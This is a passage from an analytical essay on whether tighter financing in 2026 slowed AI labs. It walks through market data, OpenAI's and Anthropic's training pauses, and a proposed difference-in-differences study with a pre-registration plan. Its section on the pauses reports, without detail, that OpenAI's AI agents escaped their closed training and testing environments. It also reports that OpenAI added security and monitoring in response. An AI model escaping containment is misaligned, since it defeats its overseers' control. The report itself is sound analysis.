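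Yang distinguishes between two of these failures. Firmus wanted a valuation almost three times what private investors had accepted in August, so it might have failed in a calm market too. AirTrunk owned working data centres with reliable tenants and offered investors a yield of about 6 percent. But ten-year US government bonds were paying 5.22 percent, and the extra 0.78 points was not enough to attract buyers. AirTrunk's failure is therefore better evidence of tighter financing than Firmus's.

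Even the high government bond yields may have partly resulted from the AI boom. The Fed's Kevin Warsh named heavy borrowing by technology companies as one reason yields had risen.

### Two labs, two markets

OpenAI's fundraising shows the clearest sign of strain at a frontier lab. According to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), the round still valued the company at $1.25 trillion after the cut from $30 billion to $20 billion that Dina described, and investors had committed about $11 billion by the start of November. OpenAI planned to approach wealthy families for more. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that a month later the company was still struggling to close the round and had lowered its target valuation as well as the amount.

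This need not mean that OpenAI had run short of money. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $20 billion buys only 1.6 percent of the company. Even at half that valuation, OpenAI could have raised the original $30 billion by selling less than 5 percent, if investors were willing to buy at that price. OpenAI and its investors may have disagreed about what the company was worth. Its annualised revenue had also reached $50 billion in September, so the missing $10 billion equalled about ten weeks of sales. But OpenAI was still making a loss, and it was presumably already spending most of that revenue on computing power.

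Anthropic's record $81 billion share sale came in the middle of the market's fall. On 19 November, their first day of trading, the shares closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price. The S&P 500 fell 2 percent that day, its sixth daily loss in a row. The next day, Anthropic's shares were down to about $86. Lichtenberg quotes James Reilly of Capital Economics, who wrote that parts of the AI ecosystem "no longer move as one".

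In October, financing tightened a lot for some developers, somewhat for OpenAI, and apparently not at all for Anthropic's share sale, so it would be a mistake to treat "AI financing" as one thing. Anthropic still needs lenders and landlords, though. Dong reports that the company's draft listing documents showed more than $500 billion of commitments for computing power and infrastructure, so the largest share sale in history would cover less than a sixth of them.

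Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was less confident about financing than Epoch AI had been. On 12 October he said that capital would be the biggest constraint, ahead of shortages of wafers and memory, according to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*. He is well placed to judge this because Broadcom guarantees much of Anthropic's chip debt. But he also expects demand for computing power to exceed supply until 2029 or 2030, as 李 (Li) reports in *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒*. As long as chips are sold out, a lab that loses funding leaves more chips for its rivals, and total computing power may hardly change.

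### Spending plans kept growing

The companies that own most of the data centres did not cut back in 2026. The research firm Morningstar, cited by Randall, estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle committed about $750 billion to capital spending in 2026 and will spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Morningstar published these figures in November, after much of the fall in share prices.

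The one hint of restraint came in the last week of October, when several large technology companies announced spending figures or forecasts that were lower than analysts had expected. A figure below expectations can still be an increase, as when a company raises its plan from $100 billion to $110 billion but analysts expected $120 billion.

Lenders will matter more in 2027 than they did in 2026. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, puts 2026 bond sales at about $99 billion for Amazon, $80 billion for Alphabet, and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. Microsoft sold none. Brill, who manages bond portfolios at Invesco, expects the large data-centre owners together to spend about $200 billion more than they earn in 2027, and Goldman Sachs expects their bond sales to rise by 60 percent that year, to $420 billion.

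Brill also says that lenders want faster repayment, more collateral, and completed buildings instead of construction sites. These tougher terms could slow the build-out even if interest rates stay the same, because a developer that can borrow only against a finished building has to find other money to construct it. Yet the wider market for company bonds remained calm, which suggests that lenders had become wary of AI projects in particular and had not stopped lending altogether.

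### What the labs did, and when

Putting the two sets of events in order makes it easier to see which could have caused which.

| Date in 2026 | Financing | Conduct of labs |
|---|---|---|
| From July | Data-centre developers sell bonds at a discount | |
| 7 August | | OpenAI slows development of its Astra model |
| 18 August | | OpenAI reveals a two-week pause in some training |
| Early September | | Anthropic has announced temporary changes to its pace |
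| 20 September | | OpenAI pauses again, until 1 October |
| 22 September | SB Energy suspends its share sale | |
| 6 October | S&P 500 reaches a record high | |
| 8 October | Firmus withdraws its listing | |
| Late October | OpenAI lowers its fundraising target | |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | |
| 30 November | | Anthropic reveals that it has delayed its next training run from November to January |
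| 2 December | OpenAI has still not closed its round | |

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents got out of the closed environments where it was training or testing them. But OpenAI also gave a reason unrelated to any accident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" abilities to attack computer systems. OpenAI's own rules required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI revealed the pause, it told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the first incident specifically.

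OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks. Some other work with Astra was also delayed until staff had moved it to more secure systems.

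OpenAI's second training pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn 2026) reported the pause in late September. OpenAI restarted training after tightening security and cutting off internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

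Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and will last at least six weeks. Its main purpose is to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and its security against theft. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with proposals for legislation. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

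*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and related projects, after moving dozens earlier in the autumn. Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the software that detects misuse. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, so the delay to the next model could be shorter than six weeks. It could also be longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its security by January.

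Neither lab stopped releasing models during the autumn, and Google kept updating its Gemini models throughout the year. But the labs had paid for most of the work behind these models before the market fell, so the releases are weak evidence about the effect of tighter money.

Slowing down doesn't necessarily make a lab more careful, either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's changes in September were a good first step but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. To judge whether the labs became more careful, we would need to know what they did with the extra time.

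### A rare break in the usual pattern

Funding and optimism about AI usually rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In autumn 2026 they moved in different directions. In August, OpenAI had described capabilities as "rapidly accelerating", and in September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Yet much of the industry was finding it harder to raise money.

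The earlier regression example, in which each unit of funding raised a lab's speed by 0.2 and each unit of optimism raised it by 0.5, shows why this helps. Suppose optimism rises by one unit while funding falls by two. Speed still rises by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, even though the loss of money holds the labs back. Good news about capabilities hides the effect of tighter money in this case, so a slowdown would be stronger evidence than usual for the capital-accelerant hypothesis.

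Unfortunately, the same good news gave the labs a reason to slow down. OpenAI slowed Astra's development because the model seemed so capable. For most of the industry's history, rivals hurried when a striking new model appeared. But if a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its own developer may stop, and then optimism no longer reliably speeds up development.

Investors worried more about profits than about capabilities. Morningstar estimated that AI labs earned about $100 billion in revenue in 2026, against the $750 billion of capital spending. In Osmonbekov (2026), *‘They are in a casino’*, Tan warned that the AI companies investors were betting on might never make a profit and that business customers were wasting money on experiments. Revenue was weak only compared with spending, since OpenAI's annualised sales roughly doubled between February and September.

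Doubts about profits could slow a lab even if it had all the money it wanted, just as labs in the contest model put in less effort when the prize is worth less. If OpenAI's managers shared their investors' doubts, they might order fewer chips for that reason alone.

Government policy changed in the same months. Amodei notes that the White House had called for steps similar to his proposal to place independent evaluators inside the labs, and officials were already planning to vet models before release. Construction also faced problems that money could not easily fix. Oracle told the developer of its New Mexico site that a late power supply should excuse Oracle from some of its obligations. Local opposition can also delay a data centre. A researcher who saw fewer sites open in 2027 would have to find out which of the unopened sites had lacked lenders and which had lacked electricity or permission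 to build.

### Did money cause the pauses?

The order of events counts against the simplest story, that falling share prices led AI companies to slow down. Both of OpenAI's pauses had ended before share prices peaked on 6 October, and Amodei had already made his first call for a slowdown.

Credit had been tightening since July, which someone could cite as evidence that money caused the pauses, but it mainly affected the companies that build data centres. A data-centre developer that sells its bonds for 98.5 cents on the dollar may build less in future, but OpenAI could still train a model in August on chips it already had. OpenAI's investors don't appear to have reduced their commitments until the end of October.

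Pausing also saves less money than it might seem to. Suppose Anthropic's lease payments repay the whole $34.5 billion chip loan in equal instalments over five years, at an average interest rate of 6 percent. Anthropic would then pay about $8.2 billion a year, or $0.9 billion every six weeks, whether or not it was training a new model. OpenAI said its security work had been very costly, and its new monitoring system used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. A company that only wanted to cut costs would probably have chosen a cheaper way to slow down.

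A pause could bring in cash if a lab used the idle chips to serve paying customers, who want more computing power than the labs can supply. To tell whether this happened, we would need to know how OpenAI and Anthropic used their chips during the pauses.

Anthropic's case is the hardest to explain by a shortage of money, because the company postponed its training run in the same month that it raised $81 billion. A lab can therefore slow down while money is plentiful. Money may still affect speed, since a poorer Anthropic might have delayed the run for longer or never planned such a large one.

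It is also possible that the money made Anthropic more careful, because a lab with plenty of cash can afford to wait six weeks. Anthropic had announced its first changes of pace by early September, well before the share sale, but it had been preparing the sale since June and may already have been counting on the proceeds. Its decision is therefore about as consistent with easy money dampening the race as with money making no difference.

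### Could a slowdown suit the labs financially?

Some people suspect that calls for a slowdown also serve to relieve the labs' finances. The EconoTimes article on whether the labs were making a strategic retreat raised this possibility in September, and economic theory gives it some support. In the contest with five labs, each spends 16 to compete for a prize of 100 and expects a profit of 4. If all five agreed to halve their effort, each would have the same chance of winning but would spend only 8, so its expected profit would triple to 12. A lab that was struggling to raise money might need such an agreement most.

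In the same model, a lab has no financial reason to slow down alone. If one lab cuts its effort to 8 while the others stay at 16, its chance of winning falls from 20 to 11 percent and its expected profit falls from 4 to 3.1. A financial motive therefore fits a call for everyone to slow down better than it fits Anthropic's decision to delay its own training run. Amodei described six weeks as a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

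No public document or testimony shows that either lab slowed down to save money. A lab could have paused both for safety and to save money, and managers who sincerely worry about safety may find it easier to pause when the next data centre is hard to finance. Internal cash forecasts could help settle the question, as could evidence that a lab had cancelled chip orders before its safety staff asked for a delay. Without such evidence, the labs' stated reasons are better supported than the suspicion that they were saving money, because the stated reasons fit the dates of the pauses and the work the labs did during them.

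### What should appear in 2027?

How much we can learn from the fall depends largely on how long money stays tight. On 19 November the S&P 500 fell below its average over the previous 200 trading days. Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial counted nearly 300 such falls since 1928 and found that the index typically climbed back above the average within four days. But when prices had been swinging widely beforehand, as they had in 2026, the index went on to drop at least another 10 percent in 60 percent of cases. If investors return early in 2027, money will have been tight for the labs only briefly, and we may learn as little from this episode as we did from the DeepSeek shock.

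If money stays tight, each answer to the question implies a different pattern.

| What to watch | If easy money speeds labs up | If money has little effect | If easy money makes labs more careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, early 2027 | Stays the same or gets longer as labs hurry less | Changes only after incidents or new rules | Gets shorter at labs that need cash |
| Computing power for research, during 2027 | Falls short of plans even where chips and power are available | Depends on the supply of chips and power | May fall as labs favour products they can sell quickly |
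| Capability scores, late 2027 | Rise more slowly, even after allowing for the safety pauses | Slow down only as much as the pauses explain | May jump early as labs rush releases |
| New data centres started, during 2027 | Fall because developers can't find lenders | Depend on power and permits | May fall too, so they reveal little |

The size of new models in 2027 will be a poor test of the hypothesis, because a large data centre that lost its funding in October 2026 would not have opened until late 2028. Anthropic's lenders are also due to keep releasing money for its chips until at least the summer of 2027. Continued growth in training compute that year could therefore mean only that it is too early to see the effect. The effect should appear sooner in cancelled chip rentals and smaller research budgets, and if neither appeared after a full year of tight money, that would be evidence against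 the hypothesis.

The safety pauses will make any slowdown harder to interpret. If Anthropic's next model arrives six weeks later than planned, the company's announced delay is enough to explain that. If the model arrives four months late, the other ten weeks or so could be due to a lack of money, a longer safety review or an ordinary technical problem. The most useful evidence would come from a lab that has finished its security work, has chips and power available, and still puts off a training run because it can't pay for it.

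## Could comparisons between labs give a cleaner test?

We can use difference-in-differences, the method from the pizza-shop example, to compare labs when money tightens for all of them. If scarce money slows labs down, it should slow OpenAI, which needs investors, more than Google DeepMind, which can rely on Alphabet's profits.

### The regression

Researchers can compare many labs at once with this regression:

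Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β(Eᵢ × Tₜ) + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the outcome for lab i in quarter t, such as the average number of days between its releases. Eᵢ, the lab's exposure, is 1 if the lab depends on outside finance and 0 if it doesn't. Tₜ is 1 in quarters when money is tight and 0 otherwise. The lab effect, αᵢ, lets each lab have its own usual pace, and the quarter effect, λₜ, captures whatever changes at all labs in the same quarter. εᵢₜ is everything else.

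We want to estimate β, the extra change at exposed labs when money tightens. Suppose exposed labs go from a release every 120 days to one every 150, while the others go from 120 to 130. Then β is 30 − 10 = 20 days. The quarter effect captures any slowdown that tight money causes equally at every lab, so β does not include it.

The quarter effect removes the influence of optimism about AI only if optimism affects all labs equally. A lab with a single line of business may respond more strongly to optimism than a division of Alphabet. Suppose each unit of optimism speeds up exposed labs by 0.5 and the others by 0.3. In autumn 2026, optimism about capabilities rose while money tightened. A one-unit rise would have sped up exposed labs by 0.2 relative to the others, which could hide a slowdown caused by lack of money.

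Exposure could also be measured as a percentage instead of a yes or no, which would use more of the information. But *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) explains that this needs a stronger assumption. We would have to assume that a lab that gets 90 percent of its money from outside would have behaved like a lab that gets 40 percent if its own share had been 40 percent. Checking that the labs moved in parallel before the shock can't confirm this, because none of them had been through it yet.

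### Which labs depend on outside money?

Anthropic is the hardest lab to classify. It had raised about $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus in October 2026, and it still had about $131 billion of that, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the cash at $122 billion. It also reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of the year, while the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets.

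The November share sale was larger than the $81 billion first reported because the banks used their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the sale and roughly $26 billion more from seven suppliers and partners (Anthropic, 2026).

Almost all this money came from investors, but Anthropic could go without new investors for a long time. A squeeze lasting a few months might not affect it at all, though it looks exposed to one lasting several years. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing power, and Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion of that, or 70 percent. The cash it held in June and the November proceeds together cover little more than half of the $441 billion. Customers, lenders or new investors will have to provide the rest.

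To get as many as eight labs, a researcher has to include some that are usually behind the leaders.

| Lab | Main source of money | Exposure in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors, lenders and customers | High |
| Anthropic | Investors, lenders and customers, with a large cash reserve | High over several years, low over several months |
| xAI | SpaceX, which sold $75 billion of shares in June | Fairly high |
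| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits, plus bonds | Low |
| Meta | Advertising profits, plus bonds | Low |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud profits, plus bonds | Low |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud profits | Lowest |
| DeepSeek | Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, as of early 2025 | Low, if that is still true |

The two groups are financially linked. Google and Microsoft were among the seven companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately in November. If Alphabet ran short of cash, Anthropic could lose both an investor and a landlord's guarantor.

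Researchers should classify the labs from accounts that predate the tightening, such as those of 30 June 2026. If they used December's accounts, a lab that had since raised money would count as unexposed, and the exposed group would contain only the labs that investors had rejected.

### Shocks that hit some labs and not others

An event that changed one lab's funding might give a cleaner test than a general funding squeeze. It would have to involve a lot of money, happen when little else changed, and affect the lab only through its finances. Four events look promising.

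The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was the main investor in a funding round that Anthropic announced in April 2022. In the forum discussion *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*, one participant estimated that the round's investors owned about 14 percent of the company, based on a reported valuation of $4 billion, which implies they had invested about $560 million.

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, but there is no sign that any cash left Anthropic. Shareholders normally can't demand their money back from a company, so they have to sell their shares to someone else. FTX's administrators found buyers in 2024. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that a fund linked to the Abu Dhabi government bought nearly $500 million worth and the trading firm Jane Street nearly $100 million. According to court papers quoted in Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B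 Anthropic stake*, the administrators had planned to sell after Anthropic's own fundraising.

When FTX went bankrupt, Anthropic lost an investor that might have contributed to its next round. But OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later, and no study could separate the effects of the two events on Anthropic's later behaviour.

The original investment is more interesting because it was large for a young company and the money came from a cryptocurrency boom rather than from progress in AI. But Anthropic had existed for only about a year and had not released a model, so there is no earlier pace to compare with its pace after the investment. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also interested in AI safety, so if Anthropic was careful afterwards, its caution may be the reason he chose it rather than a result of his money.

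In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to provide OpenAI with $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December, some of it from co-investors. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) limited the second payment to $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit business by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in some circumstances. Up to $20 billion therefore depended on a legal process.

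OpenAI finished restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, as SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records. The cut never happened, so a researcher could study only OpenAI's response to the risk of one. If OpenAI's managers saw a 20 percent chance of missing the deadline, the expected loss was $4 billion, a tenth of the whole deal. That estimate may be too high because, according to Fortune's *OpenAI finalizes 40 billion funding at 300 billion value* (2025), OpenAI could have looked for other investors to fill the gap.

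The risk doesn't seem to have held OpenAI back much, since it announced very large chip deals with AMD and Broadcom earlier in October, before it had met the condition. A change of pace after October would also be hard to interpret, because the restructuring changed OpenAI's governance and its agreement with Microsoft as well as securing the money.

Until 2022, American companies could deduct research costs from their taxable income immediately. Starting that year, a law passed in 2017 required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, with only a tenth of the cost allowed in the first. A company that had $1 billion of revenue and spent it all on domestic research could deduct only $100 million that first year, leaving a taxable profit of $900 million and a tax bill of $189 million at the 21 percent rate. A company with the same research costs but only $100 million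 of revenue would owe nothing.

The rule therefore took cash mainly from companies with large revenues, such as Alphabet and Meta, and spared labs with heavy losses. That makes it nearly useless for studying labs that depend on investors. Alphabet, meanwhile, had enough cash to pay the tax without cutting research. Companies also had four years' warning, although many expected Congress to repeal the rule before it took effect.

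In July 2025, Congress passed a law that restored the immediate deduction for domestic research and let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as AI chips at once. Both changes left companies with more cash, but they also lowered the after-tax cost of research and chips, so neither acted only through finance.

**American investment in Chinese AI.** On 2 January 2025 the US Treasury began restricting American investment in Chinese AI companies. The rules ban investment in companies developing models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and require investors to report deals involving many smaller models. They did not reduce DeepSeek's funding, because it came from High-Flyer. By the usual estimate, DeepSeek's V3 also took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, which is below the ban's threshold.

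Chinese labs such as Moonshot and Zhipu relied on outside investors, so a researcher could compare them with DeepSeek, which did not. But American investors had known since August 2023 that restrictions were coming, and many of the labs' main backers were already Chinese. In January 2025, the month the restrictions took effect, the US government also tightened chip export controls and blacklisted Zhipu, and DeepSeek released R1. If Zhipu slowed down in 2025, a lack of chips would be at least as good an explanation as a lack of American money.

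SoftBank's condition is the best documented of these shocks, but the money arrived, so researchers will probably have to rely on comparing labs during a general funding squeeze.

### Eight labs make a very small experiment

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are the exposed labs and slow down by 20 days more than the other five. Three labs could easily differ from five others by that much by chance. The usual formulas for judging whether chance explains a difference need many exposed units. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich warn in *Inference with few treated units* (2025) that these methods can be unreliable when only a few units are exposed, even if the total sample is large. Tracking the same three labs for more quarters would not solve the problem.

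A permutation test avoids those formulas. The researcher pretends that a different set of three labs was exposed, recalculates β, and repeats this for every possible set of three. Eight labs give 56 sets, including the real one. The p-value is the share of those 56 results that are at least as large as the real result, so it can't be smaller than 1/56, or 0.018. It falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the real result is the largest or second largest of the 56.

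| Exposed labs | Labs in the study | Possible sets | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 8 | 28 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.17 |

Moving Anthropic out of the exposed group halves the number of sets. If we then drop Amazon and Microsoft because their models are not at the frontier, OpenAI is the only exposed lab among six. Even the largest possible difference would then have a one-in-six chance of arising by luck, which is too high to meet the threshold.

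The test also assumes that any three labs were equally likely to be the exposed ones. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that permutation tests need stronger assumptions than other methods about who receives the treatment. Labs were not randomly assigned wealthy parent companies. Start-ups differ from divisions of large companies in age, products and how quickly they can change their plans, and any of these could affect how they behave in a downturn.

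Some labs also release far more models than others. An average of 16 gaps between releases is much steadier than an average of two, so changing which labs are labeled as exposed changes how noisy each group's average is. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) reports that permutation tests perform poorly when the exposed clusters, which here are labs, are systematically larger or smaller than the rest. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) suggests one remedy, calculating a separate estimate for each cluster and shuffling those estimates. Even a lab with two releases would then have its own estimate, but the number of labs would stay the same.

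*Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) proposes shuffling the dates as well. If money could have tightened in any of eight quarters, there would be 56 × 8 = 448 combinations, and the smallest possible p-value would fall to about 0.002.

The smaller number would not be much stronger evidence, because quarters are not interchangeable. Labs have been releasing models faster over time, and each quarter resembles the one before it.

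### How long a delay could the study detect?

Suppose the gaps between releases have a standard deviation of 60 days, and that the study has 12 gaps from exposed labs and 20 from the others after money tightens. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

60 × √(1/12 + 1/20) = 21.9 days.

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For that, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 61 days. Anthropic has been releasing a model of some kind about once a month, so only a change of at least about twice that gap would show up reliably.

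A full difference-in-differences study also has to estimate each group's pace before the tightening. If the earlier period has the same number of gaps, the standard error rises to 31 days and the detectable delay to 87 days. Gaps at the same lab also tend to be related, because a late model can delay the next one, and this usually makes the true uncertainty even larger.

Even with the smaller standard error, the study would miss a real six-week delay about half the time. It would need more than nine times as many releases to detect a 20-day delay reliably.

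A small study can also produce an exaggerated estimate. With a standard error of 21.9 days, an estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least 43 days. If the true delay were 20 days, every significant estimate of a delay would be more than twice as long. Journalists would probably hear about those estimates and not about the studies that found no significant effect.

### When every lab is a rival

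Labs react to one another's funding. Berg, Reisinger and Streitz (2021) show in *Spillover effects in empirical corporate finance* that such reactions bias estimates even when the exposed firms are chosen at random. Adding fixed effects, such as the quarter effects in the regression, can make the bias worse.

The problem is especially bad when all the labs compete with each other. Suppose that three of eight labs are exposed, and that a lab is delayed by 20 days if it loses funding and by another 2 days for each rival that does, because it feels less pressure. Each exposed lab has two exposed rivals, so it is delayed by 20 + 2 × 2 = 24 days. Each of the others has three, so it is delayed by 3 × 2 = 6 days. The study would estimate the effect at the difference, 18 days, but a crash that squeezed all eight labs would delay each by 20 + 7 × 2 = 34 days.

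Now suppose that labs hurry to take advantage of weakened rivals, so that a lab would speed up by 14 days if all seven of its rivals were squeezed. Exposed labs slow down by 16 days and the others speed up by 6, so the study's estimate is the difference, 22 days. But a crash that squeezed every lab would delay each one by only 6 days. The two cases produce almost the same estimate, although the effect of a general crash is nearly six times as large in the first.

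More data of the same kind can't separate these cases, because whether a lab is exposed determines how many exposed rivals it has. Researchers need some labs to compete more closely than others. They could measure, for example, what share of each lab's business customers also buy from an exposed lab, and see whether labs with a larger share of these customers react more. Huber (2022), in *Estimating General Equilibrium Spillovers of Large-Scale Shocks*, explains how to estimate spillovers directly, but warns of biases that standard tools can't remove, particularly when firms affect each other in several ways at once. This warning applies to labs because they compete for customers, staff, chips and investors.

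### A protocol to register in advance

Most effects of the autumn 2026 squeeze on speed should appear in 2027 or later, so researchers still have time to publish their plan before they see the results. With so few labs, a researcher who can choose the outcome, dates and exposed group afterwards will almost certainly find something. A plan could fix the following:

1. **Exposure.** Classify labs by the share of their planned spending for the next 12 months that they could not cover from cash and sales on 30 June 2026. Repeat the analysis with Anthropic in the other group.
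2. **Tight quarters.** Count a quarter as tight if AI companies pay at least 0.3 percentage points more to borrow than other financially sound companies. The gap in late September 2026 was 0.37 points.
3. **Outcomes.** Choose one measure of speed, the rise in each lab's best capability score during 2027, and one of care, the days that outside testers have with a model before its release. Exclude time spent on government review.
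4. **Safety pauses.** Report the results with and without the labs that announced pauses.
5. **Placebo dates.** Repeat the comparison for each quarter of 2025, when financing conditions were easing. Exposed labs should not appear to suffer a squeeze then.
6. **Placebo outcome.** Compare the opening dates of data centres that had all their funding before July 2026. If exposed labs' sites open late too, builders or power companies are a likelier cause than investors.
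7. **Rivals.** Publish the change at each lab and the total for all labs alongside β, and test whether labs that share more customers with exposed labs react more.

Limiting the main outcomes to two matters because each extra outcome adds a chance of a false alarm. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of outcomes. With four outcomes, the threshold would be 0.0125, and no result could pass because the smallest possible p-value is 0.018. With two, the threshold is 0.025, and only the most extreme of the 56 results can pass.

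Leaving out the labs that paused would remove OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three exposed labs. With xAI as the only exposed lab left, the test would have almost no statistical power. Researchers could instead subtract the announced length of each pause, but labs may make up some of the lost time.

The plan should also state which results would support which answer.

| Exposed labs compared with the others | What it would support | Main alternative explanation |
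|---|---|---|
| Slower progress, with as much testing or more | Easy money speeds labs up | Exposed labs lost customers or paused for safety |
| Similar progress and testing, with small margins of error | Money has little effect | The squeeze affected all labs equally |
| Similar or faster progress, with less testing | Easy money makes labs more careful | Exposed labs automated more of their tests |
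| Slower progress, with less testing | Easy money makes labs both faster and more careful | Exposed labs lost staff |
| No clear difference, with large margins of error | None of the answers | |
| Differences just as large on placebo dates | None of the answers | |

Researchers could easily mistake the fifth result for the second. If the study finds a difference of zero days with a standard error of 21.9, the true effect could still be a delay or a speed-up of about six weeks. To support the view that money has little effect, the researchers would have to state beforehand the largest effect they would ignore, and then rule out anything larger.

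### What documents and witnesses can add

A comparison of only eight labs may never be statistically convincing, but researchers can also look for evidence of why managers made particular decisions. A dated memo that postpones a training run because a funding round has shrunk would be strong evidence about that lab, regardless of the p-value from the comparison between labs.

Amodei addressed the spending link directly in 2025, when he told staff why Anthropic should consider taking money from Gulf states. He wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that capital. He had a reason to stress the need for money because he was trying to justify an unpopular decision, but his readers knew the company well.

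Anthropic's prospectus is a fuller example. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic would put independent evaluators inside the company even if other labs did not, but would adopt the rest of its proposals for pacing AI only if the whole industry did. He also reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to automate its own research. On this reading, competition determines how fast the company moves, and money matters because it lets the company keep competing.

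Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. This is a reason to believe what they write, but it also leads them to list every risk their lawyers can think of. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down how much it would sacrifice for safety. Five weeks after filing its prospectus, the company revealed that it was delaying its next training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

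The prospectus is more reliable on who can pressure managers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. The suppliers and partners that invested $26 billion in November received nonvoting shares. Outside investors therefore can't easily remove managers for going too slowly. They can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in stock.

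Court records can be better evidence than a prospectus, because they include messages that people did not expect outsiders to read. Nadella's message about IBM, from Musk's lawsuit, suggests that fear of falling behind led Microsoft to fund OpenAI. The capital-accelerant hypothesis has the opposite order, with easier money intensifying the race. But lawyers choose documents to win a case, and a trial about OpenAI's founding is unlikely to reveal the company's chip orders.

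Interviews can fill some of these gaps if the questions are specific. A manager who is asked whether money affects safety will probably say no. Interviewers will learn more by asking which experiments the lab cancelled after its funding target fell, who decided, and what reason they gave at the time. They should ask the same questions at labs with wealthy parent companies, since those labs cancel experiments too.

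Board papers from October and November 2026 would be the most useful documents on Anthropic's delayed training run. If they show that the board made the delay depend on completing the share sale, they would support the view that plentiful money lets a lab be careful. If they show that the safety team set the dates without considering cash, money probably had little to do with the decision. If they show that Anthropic had planned a longer delay and shortened it to satisfy new shareholders, that would be evidence that money speeds labs up.
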